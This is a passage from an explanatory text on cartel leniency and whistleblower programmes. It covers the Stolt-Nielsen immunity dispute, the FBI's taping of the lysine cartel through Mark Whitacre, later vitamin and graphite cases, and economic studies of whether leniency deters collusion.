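A later applicant gets a reduction only if its evidence adds significantly to what the Commission already has. If Birch would otherwise pay a fine of 100, it pays between 50 and 70 if it is the first later applicant to qualify, and at least 80 if two others qualify before it. Firms therefore still have a reason to apply quickly after another has won immunity. A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* lists three Commission cartel cases in 2025, two of which began with an application. In one, on car starter batteries, the firm that won immunity avoided a reported fine of $1.13 billion. In another, on the recycling of old cars, several later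 applicants won substantial reductions, and every party got a further 10% off for settling.

Immunity from one authority does not bind any other. If Alder and Birch had rigged tenders on both sides of the Atlantic, Alder's lawyers would have to file in Washington, Brussels and London at almost the same moment, because Birch could still be first in any of them. The Commission might also leave the case to national authorities, so EU law lets a firm that has applied to the Commission about a cartel covering more than three member states hold its place in each country with a short summary application. Alder would need a separate marker in London. Under the CMA's October 2025 guidance, only the first firm to request one before an investigation begins can be sure of avoiding fines, prosecution, director disqualification and exclusion from public contracts.

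### How the Division broke with Stolt-Nielsen

Stolt-Nielsen, a company that ships liquid chemicals in tankers, followed the American steps in order. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2008), the Division gave the company a marker, the company investigated itself and made a proffer, and the two sides then signed a conditional agreement based on the Division's model letter. The Division used the company's evidence, much of it from an executive named Richard Wingfield, to convict its partners in the cartel. According to FreightWaves' *U.S. judge blocks antitrust case against Stolt-Nielsen*, Odfjell pleaded guilty and paid $42.5 million, and Jo Tankers paid $19.5 million.

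The immunity agreement was months old when the Division decided that Stolt-Nielsen had not left the cartel promptly after its own lawyer warned the company. Dorsey & Whitney (2008) report that the Division eventually found six witnesses to support this, all former conspirators. On 8 April 2003, it began to revoke the company's immunity. It told the company to stop cooperating, agents arrested an executive, and the formal revocation followed. The Litigator (2008) notes that the Division did not first interview Stolt-Nielsen's executives or give them a chance to respond.

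Stolt-Nielsen sued in 2004 to prevent an indictment and won in the district court. The appeal court reversed the decision because judges cannot stop prosecutors from bringing a charge, though a company can rely on its agreement as a defence once charged. A grand jury indicted the company, a subsidiary, Wingfield and another executive, Samuel Cooperman, in September 2006. In November 2007 the trial judge dismissed the indictment in *United States v. Stolt-Nielsen S.A* (Kauffman, 2007). He held that the Division had failed to prove a material breach of the agreement and that it would be unfair to prosecute a company whose evidence had already helped the government to break up the cartel. The department said it was disappointed but would not appeal (May, 2007).

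The Division had good reason to object, because leniency would protect continued collusion if a company could report a cartel and keep profiting from it. After the dismissal, the Justice Department said it had to hold applicants to every requirement to preserve the programme's integrity. But the witnesses against Stolt-Nielsen came from the cartel it had exposed. Such witnesses can often reduce their own sentences by cooperating, and they have little reason to protect the firm that reported them.

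Revoking immunity is dangerous to a leniency programme because the applicant has to cooperate first. By the time the Division revokes it, the Division already has the documents and has heard the witnesses, and the other cartel members may have pleaded guilty. Even a small doubt can stop a company from applying. In the previous section's confession game, a firm that would owe single damages preferred confession to silence only if its chance of losing immunity was below 3%. Stolt-Nielsen was the first company to lose its immunity, so if the Division had signed only a hundred conditional letters by then, the overall rate would have been 1%. But a lawyer has to judge the risk for one client. That risk could be many times higher if the client has a salesman who may have kept phoning his rivals after the company told him to stop, and the company and its lawyer may not know about the calls.

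Stolt-Nielsen won in court, but nearly five years passed between the start of the revocation and the department's decision not to appeal, and the company was under indictment for the last of them. The Division later revised its model letter. An applicant now accepts that it must prove it meets the conditions for leniency, and agrees not to challenge a revocation in court until it is charged. In return, the Division promises to warn the company's lawyers before revoking leniency and to meet them if they ask. Stolt-Nielsen was denied such a meeting, but it was able to delay its indictment by suing, which applicants can no longer do.

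### Keeping the confession from claimants and prosecutors

A full confession would help customers suing for follow-on damages, which gives a firm a reason not to write one. The Division keeps an applicant's identity confidential and does not share the applicant's evidence with foreign authorities without its consent. American customers can still get much of the material from the applicant, which has to help them if it wants to pay single instead of treble damages.

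European law protects the confession more directly. The Commission lets a firm make its statement orally, so that the firm has no written copy that an American court could order it to hand over. A 2014 EU directive bars national courts hearing damages claims from ordering anyone to disclose a leniency statement. The protection doesn't cover emails, price lists or minutes that existed before the investigation, because otherwise a cartel member could hide them from its customers by giving them to the authority.

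Confessions are harder to keep from criminal prosecutors, since they may work for the same state as the competition authority. WilmerHale (2026) describes a case in Austria, where FL und KM Baugesellschaft and a second builder confessed to the competition authority about bid rigging and received lower fines. The public prosecutor, who was investigating the same tenders, then obtained the authority's file, including the confessions. The two companies asked the prosecutor to remove and disregard the confessions, and a Vienna court referred the question to the European Court of Justice.

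The Court ruled in October 2025 that EU law does not stop a competition authority from giving leniency statements to a prosecutor, but that national rules must still protect the statements well enough to keep leniency working. In each criminal case, a judge must decide on access by weighing a defendant's need for the statements in his defence against the public interest in confidentiality. The Court also held that the protection covers only the statement and any submission made to settle the case, not the annexes, tables and presentations that come with them.

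This ruling poses a greater risk to managers than to their companies. The manager who rigged the bids is often the company's best witness, and a prosecutor may now read his account. EU law requires full protection from prosecution only for the staff of firms that apply for immunity, and the Austrian builders had received only reduced fines. In countries that imprison people for bid rigging, a manager whose firm would be second to apply therefore has a reason to argue against applying.

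### Paying an employee for a tip

An employee who took no part in the cartel does not face prosecution, so leniency gives him no reason to report it, and he risks his job and career if he does. A 2019 law bans American employers from retaliating. In July 2025 the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the US Postal Service also began offering whistleblowers up to 30% of the criminal fine (Justice Department, 2025).

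The Postal Service is involved because it already had the legal power to pay rewards out of criminal penalties for crimes that affect it. The law firm Paul, Weiss lists the other conditions. The tip must lead to a criminal fine or equivalent payment of at least $1 million. The reward is then normally 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, so the smallest ordinary reward is $150,000. The informant must come forward voluntarily with information the government does not have. Anyone who led the scheme or coerced others is ineligible, and information learned through the company's compliance department or from privileged talks with its lawyers does not qualify. The Division can pay a lesser participant but may reduce the reward.

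The first whistleblower payment came in January 2026. EBlock, which runs online auctions of used vehicles, had bought a smaller auction company whose employees were secretly agreeing with a rival over who would bid on which car and placing fake bids to push up prices. The employees continued after the sale and hid the scheme from EBlock. After a whistleblower reported it, EBlock agreed to pay $3.28 million in return for a deferred prosecution, according to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*. The whistleblower received $1 million, slightly more than 30%. Mondaq's *DOJ's First Antitrust Whistleblower Payout Signals A New Enforcement Playbook* puts the affected trade at $16.2 million, so the case was small. It was linked to the Postal Service because people had mailed the cars' titles, and few industries could avoid such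 a slight connection.

An antitrust informant still has to wait for his reward until the government has a fine to pay it from. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a separate scheme for tips about fraud, which pays an initial award when a tip leads to criminal charges. Early payment helps an employee who has lost his salary and can't wait for the case to end.

Rewards elsewhere are a much smaller share of the fine. The CMA raised its maximum from £100,000 to £250,000 in 2023. That is about 0.4% of the fines in the demolition case, where a 30% reward would have been about £18 million. South Korea's Fair Trade Commission has paid for cartel tips since the 2000s. In 2021, when its ceiling was 3 billion won, it paid about 1.75 billion won (roughly $1.5 million) to an informant who reported steelmakers for colluding over scrap prices. That was more than the first American award,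 but only about 0.6% of the steelmakers' fines. A fixed ceiling is cheaper and easier to defend in public, but it is a weak offer to a well-paid executive, who may lose more than £250,000 if reporting the cartel ends his career.

The American scheme also puts pressure on companies. In *Acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General Daniel Glad Delivers Keynote*, Glad told cartel lawyers in March 2026 that companies now race their own employees, as well as each other, to report. If Alder's dispatcher reports the cartel on Monday and Alder calls on Tuesday, Alder can no longer get Type A leniency because the Division already knows about the cartel. Alder may still get Type B, but its executives are not guaranteed leniency. Employees also have a reason to report first, because those who have to cooperate as part of their company's application cannot claim a reward for the same information.

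The risk of an employee's tip could give a firm a much stronger reason to confess. In the confession game, a silent firm had a 15% chance of conviction, and confessing paid only if the firm expected less than fourteen months of further cartel profit. If ten employees know of the cartel, each has a 2% chance of reporting it, and a report always leads to a conviction, the chance that at least one reports is 18%. This raises the total risk of conviction to about 31%, and confessing then pays for a firm that expects up to ten years of further profit. Glad pointed out in May that many more people can see a cartel that works through shared pricing software, including the engineers who built it and the staff who sold it. With thirty such people, the chance of a report would be 45%.

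Glad has described a surge of tips, and Assefi a "frenzy", but neither gave figures. The EBlock case shows that a reward can produce a tip that leads to a fine. It does not show that companies are confessing sooner, since EBlock cooperated only after the government approached it. A tip might even discourage a confession, because the executives who decide whether to apply for leniency lose their automatic protection once an employee has reported the cartel, and some may prefer to fight the case.

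Defence lawyers also object that a jury will distrust a witness who profits from a conviction. Glad replied that every cooperating witness has baggage, and that the same lawyers did not complain when their own clients testified in exchange for immunity. The comparison is fair on motive, but no jury has yet judged the testimony of a paid antitrust informant, because EBlock settled. The Division can also use other evidence. Glad said he wants whistleblowers who bring documents and help investigators set up wiretaps and undercover operations, so that the jury hears the conspirators themselves.

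## Using an insider to record a cartel: the lysine case

In a case from the 1990s, prosecutors got the kind of evidence Glad wants, cartel members speaking for themselves. Between November 1992 and June 1995, Mark Whitacre, an executive at the American grain processor Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), secretly recorded his bosses and their Asian competitors fixing the world price of lysine, an animal feed additive. The court record is a safer guide to the case than the book and film that made it famous. Kanne (2000) set out the facts in *United States of America v. Michael D. Andreas and Terrance S. Wilson*, the federal appeal court's opinion on two of the convictions.

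### Five producers and a price war

Lysine is an amino acid that makes chickens and pigs grow faster. Producers ferment sugar with microorganisms that excrete lysine, and sell the lysine to feed makers, who choose a supplier almost entirely on price. World sales exceeded $600 million a year.

Until the 1990s three companies made all of the world's lysine: Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko of Japan, and Miwon of South Korea, later renamed Sewon. They sometimes fixed prices, at up to $3.00 a pound. In 1991 ADM opened a plant in Decatur, Illinois, that could produce two or three times as much as any other. A second Korean company, Cheil Jedang, entered the market at about the same time. The price fell to about 70 cents a pound.

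Kyowa Hakko then arranged a meeting with Ajinomoto and ADM in Mexico City in June 1992, partly because the city was outside American jurisdiction. Whitacre went with Terrance Wilson, who ran ADM's corn processing division and had already helped run a citric acid cartel. The three companies easily agreed to raise the price in North America and Europe to $1.05 by October and $1.20 by December. Within a few months lysine was selling at $1.05.

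That was a 50% increase, but it doesn't measure what the cartel cost buyers. The starting price of 70 cents came from a price war, and the price of lysine also depends on the prices of soya and fish meal, which farmers can use instead. The competitive price may have been somewhere between the two prices.

The companies could not agree on how much each would sell. ADM wanted a third of the market, and Ajinomoto, the old leader, thought ADM deserved less. Without limits on volume, each company could gain by quietly undercutting the agreed price, as Alder could in the salt market.

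### How Whitacre came to work for the FBI

Whitacre joined ADM in 1989, aged 32, as president of the division that would make lysine. In 1992 he began stealing from the company by submitting false invoices for work by outside firms, which passed the money on to his bank accounts abroad.

That summer Whitacre invented a saboteur to cover up the thefts. The new plant had struggled to keep its fermentation tanks free of contamination, so the story was believable. He told Michael Andreas, ADM's vice chairman, that an Ajinomoto engineer had offered to name the saboteur for $10 million. Dwayne Andreas, who headed the company, feared a diplomatic quarrel with Japan and called the CIA, which passed the matter to the FBI.

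Brian Shepard, the FBI agent on the case, asked to tap Whitacre's home telephone to record the next demand. Whitacre knew that no demand would come and that Shepard would then realise the story was a hoax. He confessed and, to save himself, agreed to help the FBI investigate price fixing at ADM. He did not mention the thefts, and he kept stealing.

The government learned of the lysine cartel while investigating an extortion that had never happened. This was not a leniency case, because the 1978 policy then in force accepted confessions only from companies and ADM never made one. Whitacre had a personal agreement that the government would not prosecute him.

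### What the FBI recorded

The FBI gave Whitacre one recorder for his breast pocket and another for his briefcase, and tapped one of his home telephones. He made between 120 and 130 tapes. The first, on 9 November 1992, recorded a conversation with Kyowa's Masaru Yamamoto. FBI agents met him more than 150 times. They also hid remote-controlled video cameras, one of them in a lamp, in the rooms where the cartel met, and posed as hotel staff.

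The price agreement was failing by then. Lysine prices fell in the spring of 1993 as companies underbid one another. At a meeting in Vancouver that June, the Asian producers proposed a tonnage for each company, but Wilson rejected this because it gave ADM less than a third. Another attempt in Paris in October failed. The dispute then went to the companies' senior managers, and on 25 October Michael Andreas met Ajinomoto's Kazutoshi Yamada in Irvine, California, in front of a hidden camera.

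The executives in the video expected the lysine market to grow by about 14,000 tons in 1994. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cartel Members Allocate Worldwide Sales Volumes*, a transcript of part of the video, records how they divided this growth. They gave 2,000 tons each to Kyowa, Miwon and Cheil, none of which was represented at the meeting, and kept the remaining 8,000 for themselves. Andreas then warned that if the others refused, ADM would use its spare capacity to grow by 20,000 tons instead of 5,000, according to a second Department of Justice transcript, *Co-Conspirator Threatens Retaliation If Others Don't Agree to Proposed Market Allocation Scheme*.

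The threat worked, though ADM had to accept less than a third of the market in return for a large part of its growth. The producers settled the details in Tokyo:

| Producer | Tons allotted for 1994 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ajinomoto | 84,000 | 34% |
| ADM | 67,000 | 27% |
| Kyowa Hakko | 46,000 | 19% |
| Miwon | 34,000 | 14% |
| Cheil Jedang | 14,000 | 6% |

Cheil was not part of the Tokyo deal. It joined in March 1994, after the others had raised its allotment to 17,000 tons.

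Wilson also proposed a way to enforce the allotments. Each producer would telephone its monthly sales to Kanji Mimoto of Ajinomoto, who kept a running table. At the end of the year, a company that had sold more than its allotment would buy an amount of lysine equal to the excess from companies that had sold less than theirs.

Suppose ADM cut its price by 10 cents a pound and won an extra 2,000 tons. At the end of the year it would have to buy 2,000 tons from its partners, leaving it with its original volume, sold at the lower price. On 67,000 tons, a 10-cent cut would cost at least $13 million. Mimoto testified that once the others had guaranteed his company's volume, lowering the price was "very silly".

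The sales reports also helped members deal with rumours. A feed maker could claim that a rival had offered it a lower price, and the seller had no easy way to check. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Co-Conspirator Explains How End-Of-Year Compensation Scheme Eliminates Incentive To Cheat On Cartel* records that, at a meeting in Maui on 10 March 1994, Wilson told Mimoto to ignore such claims because the members were giving one another their volumes. If a member was undercutting the others, the extra sales would appear in its figures. The system still relied on honest reporting, since each company supplied its own numbers.

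At the same meeting Whitacre said ADM was selling in the United States at least 10 cents below the $1.20 target. Wilson advised against going straight back to $1.20, and the group settled on $1.16 for a full truckload. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cartel Members Fix Prices on a Global Basis*, Whitacre asks "1.16, you agree?", others repeat the figure, and he adds that it takes effect the next day.

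When Whitacre suggested meeting on Maui in a recorded call in July 1993, Mimoto objected that Hawaii was "still the United States". According to *Caught In The Act* (Hammond, 2005), the convenient location and nearby golf courses helped to change his mind.

The members also needed a reason to be seen together. They set up an amino acid working group within a genuine European trade association and sent it false agendas. Witnesses said the group discussed none of the listed topics except "Miscellaneous", which meant prices and volumes.

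For a meeting in Atlanta in January 1995, the cartel members used a poultry trade fair as cover and arrived at staggered times. On the video, they joke that the empty chairs are for their biggest customers, the FBI and the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces competition law. An FBI agent dressed as a hotel employee then knocks at the door to return Whitacre's briefcase, which he had left in the restaurant with the recorder inside.

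The members then reported their sales for December so that Mimoto could complete his table for 1994. Each had finished close to its allotment.

### Why the tapes proved an agreement

Lysine is the same whoever makes it, so matching prices alone would have been weak evidence of a cartel. In the Maui video, the jury could watch competitors agree to a price, to the cent, and the date they would start charging it.

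The tapes also limited what the defendants could say. When FBI agents questioned Andreas and Wilson on the day of the raids, both denied knowing of any agreement. By the trial they had heard the tapes and no longer denied knowledge. Their lawyers argued instead that ADM had only pretended to agree, to get information from the Asian companies and take their customers.

The appeal court accepted that someone who only pretends to agree commits no crime, but it found no evidence of pretence. ADM's representatives had proposed the measures for checking sales, which would have exposed any cheating by ADM. Prosecutors also told the jury that ADM had come within tenths of a percentage point of its agreed 27% share, according to The Agribusiness Examiner (1998), a newsletter critical of large food companies.

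The defence also argued that prosecutors should have had to prove that the sales allotments harmed competition. The court disagreed and treated the allotments as illegal in themselves, like price fixing, because they limit output and so raise prices.

### The raids, the pleas and the trial

The FBI searched ADM's offices in Decatur and those of an Ajinomoto subsidiary in Chicago on 27 June 1995. The subsidiary alerted Tokyo, where Ajinomoto began destroying evidence. Mimoto forgot about some papers at his home and later gave them to the FBI. They included internal reports on the meetings in Mexico City and in Paris in October 1992, both held before Whitacre started recording.

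In August 1996, three foreign-owned companies and three executives became the first to agree to plead guilty. They also agreed to pay more than $20 million between them and help investigators with the case against ADM (*3 Firms to Pay $20 Million in Lysine Price-Fixing Case*, Los Angeles Times, 1996). A Korean company settled in December for $1.25 million.

In October 1996, ADM agreed to plead guilty and pay a $100 million fine, nearly seven times the previous antitrust record. The fine consisted of $70 million for lysine and $30 million for citric acid, according to CNNfn's *ADM to plead guilty* (1996). The lysine part was about 42% of the $168 million that the courts later used as a conservative estimate of ADM's affected sales, but it was small compared with the company's worldwide sales, which were $14 billion in 1999. In return for ADM's plea and cooperation, the government promised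 not to charge any current ADM employee except Andreas and Wilson.

In December a grand jury indicted Andreas, Wilson, Whitacre and Yamada. Yamada was still a fugitive in 2000. After a two-month trial, a jury convicted the three Americans in September 1998. Andreas and Wilson each received 24 months in prison.

Both men appealed, and so did the government, which wanted longer sentences. In June 2000 the appeal court upheld the convictions and sent the case back for resentencing. The trial judge had thought Andreas and Wilson no more culpable than the other conspirators, but the appeal court found that Andreas had used ADM's market power to force the others into line and that Wilson had run the meetings. The maximum sentence for price fixing was then three years, so the ruling could add at most a year to each man's sentence.

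### The trouble with Whitacre

Apart from his access, Whitacre was a very poor informant. He lied to the FBI, failed polygraph tests and boasted to his gardener that he was a mole. He expected to become president of ADM once his bosses had gone to prison. He stole at least $9 million by Kanne's account and more than $10 million by Hammond's, some of it while he was working for the government.

When the government found out, it withdrew its promise not to prosecute him. Whitacre went to prison for nine years for embezzlement and was convicted with the others in the cartel case. He claimed the money was a secret bonus of a kind ADM routinely paid its executives. NPR Illinois (2001) reported that the FBI found this extremely implausible.

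His dishonesty gave the defence its best line of attack. Andreas and Wilson argued that Whitacre had recorded only what would incriminate them, and gaps in the FBI's records made this hard to rule out. Whitacre called Ajinomoto and Kyowa 114 times, and 80 of those calls had neither a tape nor the report that the FBI's rules required. The trial judge wrote that the agents' supervision of him and their failure to follow their own rules "border on gross negligence".

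In April 1997, after learning he would be indicted, Whitacre also claimed that Shepard had ordered him to destroy tapes. He later withdrew the claim under oath. Records showed that he had been in another state on the day he said he received the order.

The appeal court still upheld the use of the tapes as evidence. It reasoned that Whitacre's lies could not have affected the accuracy of his recorder. People who had attended the meetings confirmed what was on the tapes, and an expert found no sign of editing, though a few tapes had been reused. The defendants had no evidence that anything in the 80 unrecorded calls would have helped their case, but nobody can now know what was said in them.

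Federal law also bans many secret recordings, but it lets a participant in a conversation record it when acting for the government. The defence argued that the FBI had supervised Whitacre too loosely for this exception to apply. The court disagreed because agents had asked him to record, supplied and explained the equipment, told him which conversations to tape, and met him regularly to collect the recordings.

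Whitacre refused to testify at the trial, as was his right, but prosecutors could do without his testimony because little of the case depended on his word. Mimoto, Yamamoto and two other executives from the Asian companies and their subsidiaries testified instead, and Mimoto's papers covered the months before the taping began. If prosecutors had relied on Whitacre's account of the meetings, they would have lost their main witness when they withdrew his immunity. An authority with a single insider therefore has good reason to use him mainly to get evidence that others can confirm, such as video from its own cameras.

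An authority should also find out early why an insider is cooperating. The FBI knew from the start that Whitacre had invented an extortion plot, so it had reason to ask what the plot was meant to hide. An audit of his division's invoices might have exposed his thefts in 1992, but it might also have alerted ADM to the FBI's interest.

Buyers kept overpaying for lysine while the FBI gathered better evidence. Connor (1998) estimated that the lysine and citric acid cartels overcharged American buyers by at least $250 million in 1994 and 1995, and the FBI was recording the lysine cartel for most of that time. If it had raided ADM in the summer of 1993, it would have stopped the lysine cartel two years sooner, but it would not have had the Irvine video of Andreas dividing the market.

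Whitacre's sentence may also discourage other insiders from coming forward. He received nine years for theft, while the men he had exposed received two years for price fixing. An executive with something else to hide could reasonably decide not to call the FBI.

### From lysine to citric acid

The lysine tapes gave investigators a lead on a second cartel, in citric acid, an additive used in food and drinks. Wilson told the group in Maui that its scheme would work almost exactly like the one in citric acid, and the conspirators referred to that market in other recorded meetings. The tapes also suggested collusion in corn sweeteners, according to the chapter *U.S. Government Prosecutions*, but ADM's plea agreement ended the corn sweetener inquiry.

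Prosecutors needed a witness to learn how the citric acid cartel worked. In October 1996, days before ADM's plea, they promised Barrie Cox, who ran the company's European food additives business, that they would not use his statements against him. Cox explained that producers with about two-thirds of the world market had fixed prices and sales quotas from 1991 to 1995. They reported their sales every month to one member, and a company that exceeded its quota had to buy from one that had fallen short the next year.

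Cox later testified at the lysine trial, and his evidence explained why Wilson, ADM's head of corn processing, had attended meetings about lysine. ADM had sent him to teach Whitacre how to run a cartel.

Hammond writes that the lysine investigation eventually exposed cartels in three more chemicals: sodium gluconate, sodium erythorbate and maltol. Across all five markets, American courts convicted 10 companies and 11 individuals, and the fines exceeded $225 million.

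### Did the case make amnesty more credible?

Officials in the Antitrust Division saw the lysine case as a warning to other cartels. When ADM pleaded guilty, Attorney General Janet Reno said that the fine should send a message to the entire world. In April 2000 the Division began giving company lawyers free copies of the tapes. *The Antitrust Division's International Anti-Cartel Enforcement Program* (Klein, 2000), by the Division's head, called the tapes the "single greatest antitrust compliance tool ever created".

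The confession game gives a reason to link the lysine case with amnesty. ADM's fine showed how large the penalty could be, and the tapes showed that a trusted colleague might be working for the FBI. An executive who had watched the tapes would find it harder to assume that every other cartel member would stay silent.

There is some evidence that cartels took notice. In a speech at the same conference, Griffin (2000), a deputy head of the Division, reported that defendants in several later cases had told prosecutors that their cartels began avoiding meetings in the United States after the lysine investigation became public in 1995. This only shows that these cartels feared American investigators, and they responded by moving their meetings rather than confessing.

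The effect on amnesty applications is harder to establish. Griffin presented their rise alongside the 1993 reform and did not attribute it to lysine. He gave only an average for several years, which cannot show whether applications jumped in 1993, when the rule changed, or in late 1996, when ADM paid. Klawiter makes the clearest claim of a link, recalling that ADM's fine changed defence lawyers' minds, which is plausible but rests on one practitioner's memory.

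## Judging whether leniency catches and deters cartels

After ADM's plea, the Antitrust Division prosecuted a series of international cartels with help from members that had confessed. Its officials took this as proof that leniency worked. Economists have found it harder to judge whether it does, because the programme is meant to prevent secret agreements and nobody can count the ones that are never discovered.

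### Three cartels and their confessors

The largest of these cartels raised the price of vitamins from January 1990 to February 1999 and affected more than $5 billion of sales, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *F. Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF Agree to Pay Record Criminal Fines* (1999). Rhône-Poulenc, the first of the big producers to confess, paid no fine, while Roche and BASF together paid $725 million. Kuno Sommer, Roche's former head of vitamin marketing, agreed to serve four months in prison for his part in the cartel and for lying to investigators in 1997. *When Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Applying for Corporate Amnesty* (Hammond, 2001) reports that by March 2001 the department's Antitrust Division had prosecuted 11 companies and 13 individuals over 12 vitamin markets, with fines of nearly $1 billion.

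Rhône-Poulenc still had to pay its customers. It was one of seven vitamin makers (Natural Products Insider, *Vitamin Suit Settled*) that agreed to pay about 300 corporate buyers more than $1 billion (Los Angeles Times, November 1999).

The second cartel sold graphite electrodes, which carry the current in furnaces that melt scrap steel. The Carbide/Graphite Group of Pittsburgh already had amnesty when prosecutors charged the first of its partners, Showa Denko Carbon, in February 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998). Showa Denko, the next to cooperate, paid $32.5 million. UCAR followed and paid $110 million, then SGL paid $135 million. The U.S. Department of Justice also records fines of $6 million for Tokai Carbon and $10 million for SGL's chief executive, Robert Koehler, then the largest antitrust fine on an individual. Mitsubishi went to trial, lost and paid $134 million, according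 to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sherman Act Violations Yielding a Fine of $10 Million or More*. The fines depended partly on each company's sales, so they do not show how much a company saved by cooperating early.

The third case involved the auction houses Christie's and Sotheby's, which had colluded on the commissions they charged sellers. Christie's confessed and paid no fine. Sotheby's pleaded guilty and paid $45 million. Hammond attributes the guilty plea directly to Christie's cooperation. Of the three cases, this one is closest to the two-firm confession game.

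### What the official totals can prove

Hammond reported that applications to the Division rose from one a year before 1993 to more than ten times that rate by 2001 and nearly twenty times by 2004. GAO's count for the six years before June 2004 averages only 13 a year. Hammond and GAO may have counted different things, perhaps one counting all applications and the other only successful ones, but both counts imply a large increase.

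Fines grew too, and between 1998 and 2004 six companies each paid more than the $100 million that ADM had paid. By November 2004, companies had paid over $2.5 billion in fines for antitrust crimes since 1997, and Hammond said that over 90% of it came from investigations that leniency applicants had assisted.

An applicant can help an investigation that has already begun. Roche and BASF account for more than a quarter of the $2.5 billion, and the Division was investigating vitamin makers before Rhône-Poulenc confessed. The total is therefore stronger evidence that confessions help convict cartels than that they reveal them.

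The number of convictions also depends on the number of cartels. Convictions could double because the authority is catching twice the share of cartels or because there are twice as many cartels. A programme that deterred most cartels would eventually produce fewer convictions, so it would look like a failure if judged by convictions. Harrington and Chang (2009), in *Birth and Death of Cartels*, call this the fundamental obstacle to judging any cartel policy, since researchers observe only the cartels that authorities discover.

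### Miller's test

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, drew inferences from discovered cartels alone by studying how the number of discoveries changed after the 1993 reform. He used all the charges that the Division issued in cartel cases from 1985 to 2005.

Suppose a simplified economy has 2,000 markets. Each year a cartel forms in 5% of the competitive markets, 10% of existing cartels collapse on their own, and the authority discovers another 5%. The number of cartels settles at 500, because at that level 75 form and 75 end each year. The authority discovers 25 of the 75 that end. Now suppose leniency doubles the yearly chance of discovery to 10%.

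| | Cartels | Discoveries per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before leniency | 500 | 25 |
| First year of leniency | 500 | 50 |
| Later, if cartels form as often as before | 400 | 40 |
| Later, if cartels form half as often | 222 | 22 |

Discoveries jump in the first year because the authority is catching more of the cartels that already exist, so a jump is a sign of better detection. Discoveries then decline whether or not fewer cartels are forming, since there are fewer left to find. But they return to roughly their old level only if fewer cartels are forming, so a full return is a sign of deterrence.

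Miller found that cartel discoveries in the United States rose immediately after the new policy and then quickly fell back to their earlier level, as summarised in *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a background paper for the OECD. The rise remained after Miller allowed for the Division's budget, the size of its fines and the tendency of its caseload to grow when the economy is weak.

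The conclusion about deterrence assumes that discovered cartels resemble undiscovered ones and that the higher chance of discovery lasted. If that chance fell back from 10% to 5% in the example, discoveries would also return to 25 a year, with 500 cartels still operating. This could well happen if confessions crowd out other detection work, as in Harrington and Chang's model. The fall in discoveries would then reflect weaker detection rather than fewer cartels, and the two are hard to tell apart using Miller's data.

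The timing of the jump is also puzzling. If defence lawyers saw little reason to use the new policy until late 1996, as Klawiter recalled, confessions can hardly explain a jump soon after August 1993. Bingaman, who had just taken over the Division, could have increased discoveries in other ways. Or Klawiter's memory may reflect the large companies he advised, and smaller firms may have confessed sooner.

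### Evidence from Europe and across countries

Brenner (2009) studied the European Commission's first leniency programme, from 1996, and found no evidence that it made collusion harder. This need not contradict Miller's findings, because the 1996 programme offered firms much less certainty than the American policy did. Brenner's data ended in 2003, too early to judge the Commission's 2002 reform, which introduced full immunity.

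Zhou (2011), in *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels*, examined that reform using the lifespans of 126 cartels that the Commission discovered between 1985 and 2011. When detection improves, the least stable cartels break up at once. The cartels left to discover are more stable and tend to be older, so the average lifespan of discovered cartels rises at first. Later it falls, because the remaining cartels also break up sooner. Zhou found a large and statistically significant initial rise in the European data. He argued that earlier researchers, including Brenner, had missed the pattern because they did not properly separate the short run from the long run.

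The later fall is much less certain. Only five of the European cartels had formed after the 2002 reform, so Zhou relied on American data, which included 40 cartels that formed after the 1993 policy. But recent cartels look short-lived in any such data, because the longer-lasting ones have not yet been discovered. A cartel that formed after February 2002 and that the Commission discovered by the end of 2011 must have lasted less than ten years, while the average across the whole European sample was more than eight.

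Confessions could also cause part of the initial rise in recorded cartel lifespans. An insider can testify about a cartel's early years, for which an authority relying on seized documents may have no proof. The recorded lifespan would then be longer even if the cartel had lasted no longer than others.

*The Effects of Global Leniency Programs on Margins and Mergers* (Dong, Massa and Žaldokas, 2019) avoids the problem of undiscovered cartels by examining the profit margins of ordinary companies in many countries that adopted leniency laws at different dates. Margins fell after a country adopted such a law, as they would if some cartels broke up or never formed. This is better evidence of deterrence than a count of convictions. However, a government that introduces leniency may also be raising fines, hiring investigators or opening its markets to imports, and each of these could lower margins.

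The same researchers found that companies merged more after leniency laws were passed. Marx and Zhou (2015) reported a similar increase among former cartel members. If Alder and Birch merge, they can charge £72 for road salt without a secret agreement, so buyers may lose part of what they gained when the cartel ended. Leniency cannot prevent this, so merger control would have to.

### Cartels in the laboratory

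Experimenters can observe every cartel, including those nobody reports. In a typical study, volunteers playing for money act as rival sellers of the same product over many rounds. They decide whether to agree on a price, and then each chooses what to charge, so anyone can undercut the others. The experimenter punishes some cartels at random. In the leniency version, a member can report the cartel to escape the penalty.

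Fewer cartels generally form in the leniency version. Some studies also find that the cartels that do form charge higher prices, which could be due to selection. Suppose three groups would charge 62, 68 and 74 without leniency, an average of 68. If leniency prevents only the cartel that would charge 62, the average rises to 71 even though no group has raised its price.

In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni and colleagues (2012) found that leniency also made the surviving cartels more stable. Players in the experiment seemed to expect lower prices after a betrayal, so they had more to lose by cheating. Prices fell reliably only when the experimenters also rewarded reporting, which supports Spagnolo's argument that immunity may be too small an incentive.

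These results show how people respond to the rules when the stakes are small. In an actual cartel, a sales manager may fear prison while the board worries about a lawsuit, and neither knows how likely they are to be caught. The experiments are therefore more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how many real cartels a rule would prevent.

### How quickly firms confess

Officials often describe leniency as a race. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, checked this against 338 applications in cases that the European Commission decided between 1996 and 2014. Firms filed 184 of them, or 54%, after the investigation had opened. The gap between successive applications in the same cartel averaged about 32 weeks, with a median of about 16. Zhou also cites an estimate that 80% to 90% of American applications came after the Antitrust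 Division had begun investigating.

Long gaps do not by themselves disprove the idea that firms race to confess. When one firm confesses, the others may not know until the Commission raids them, and the raid may take months to prepare. Later applicants also need time to gather evidence that adds enough to the Commission's case to earn a reduction.

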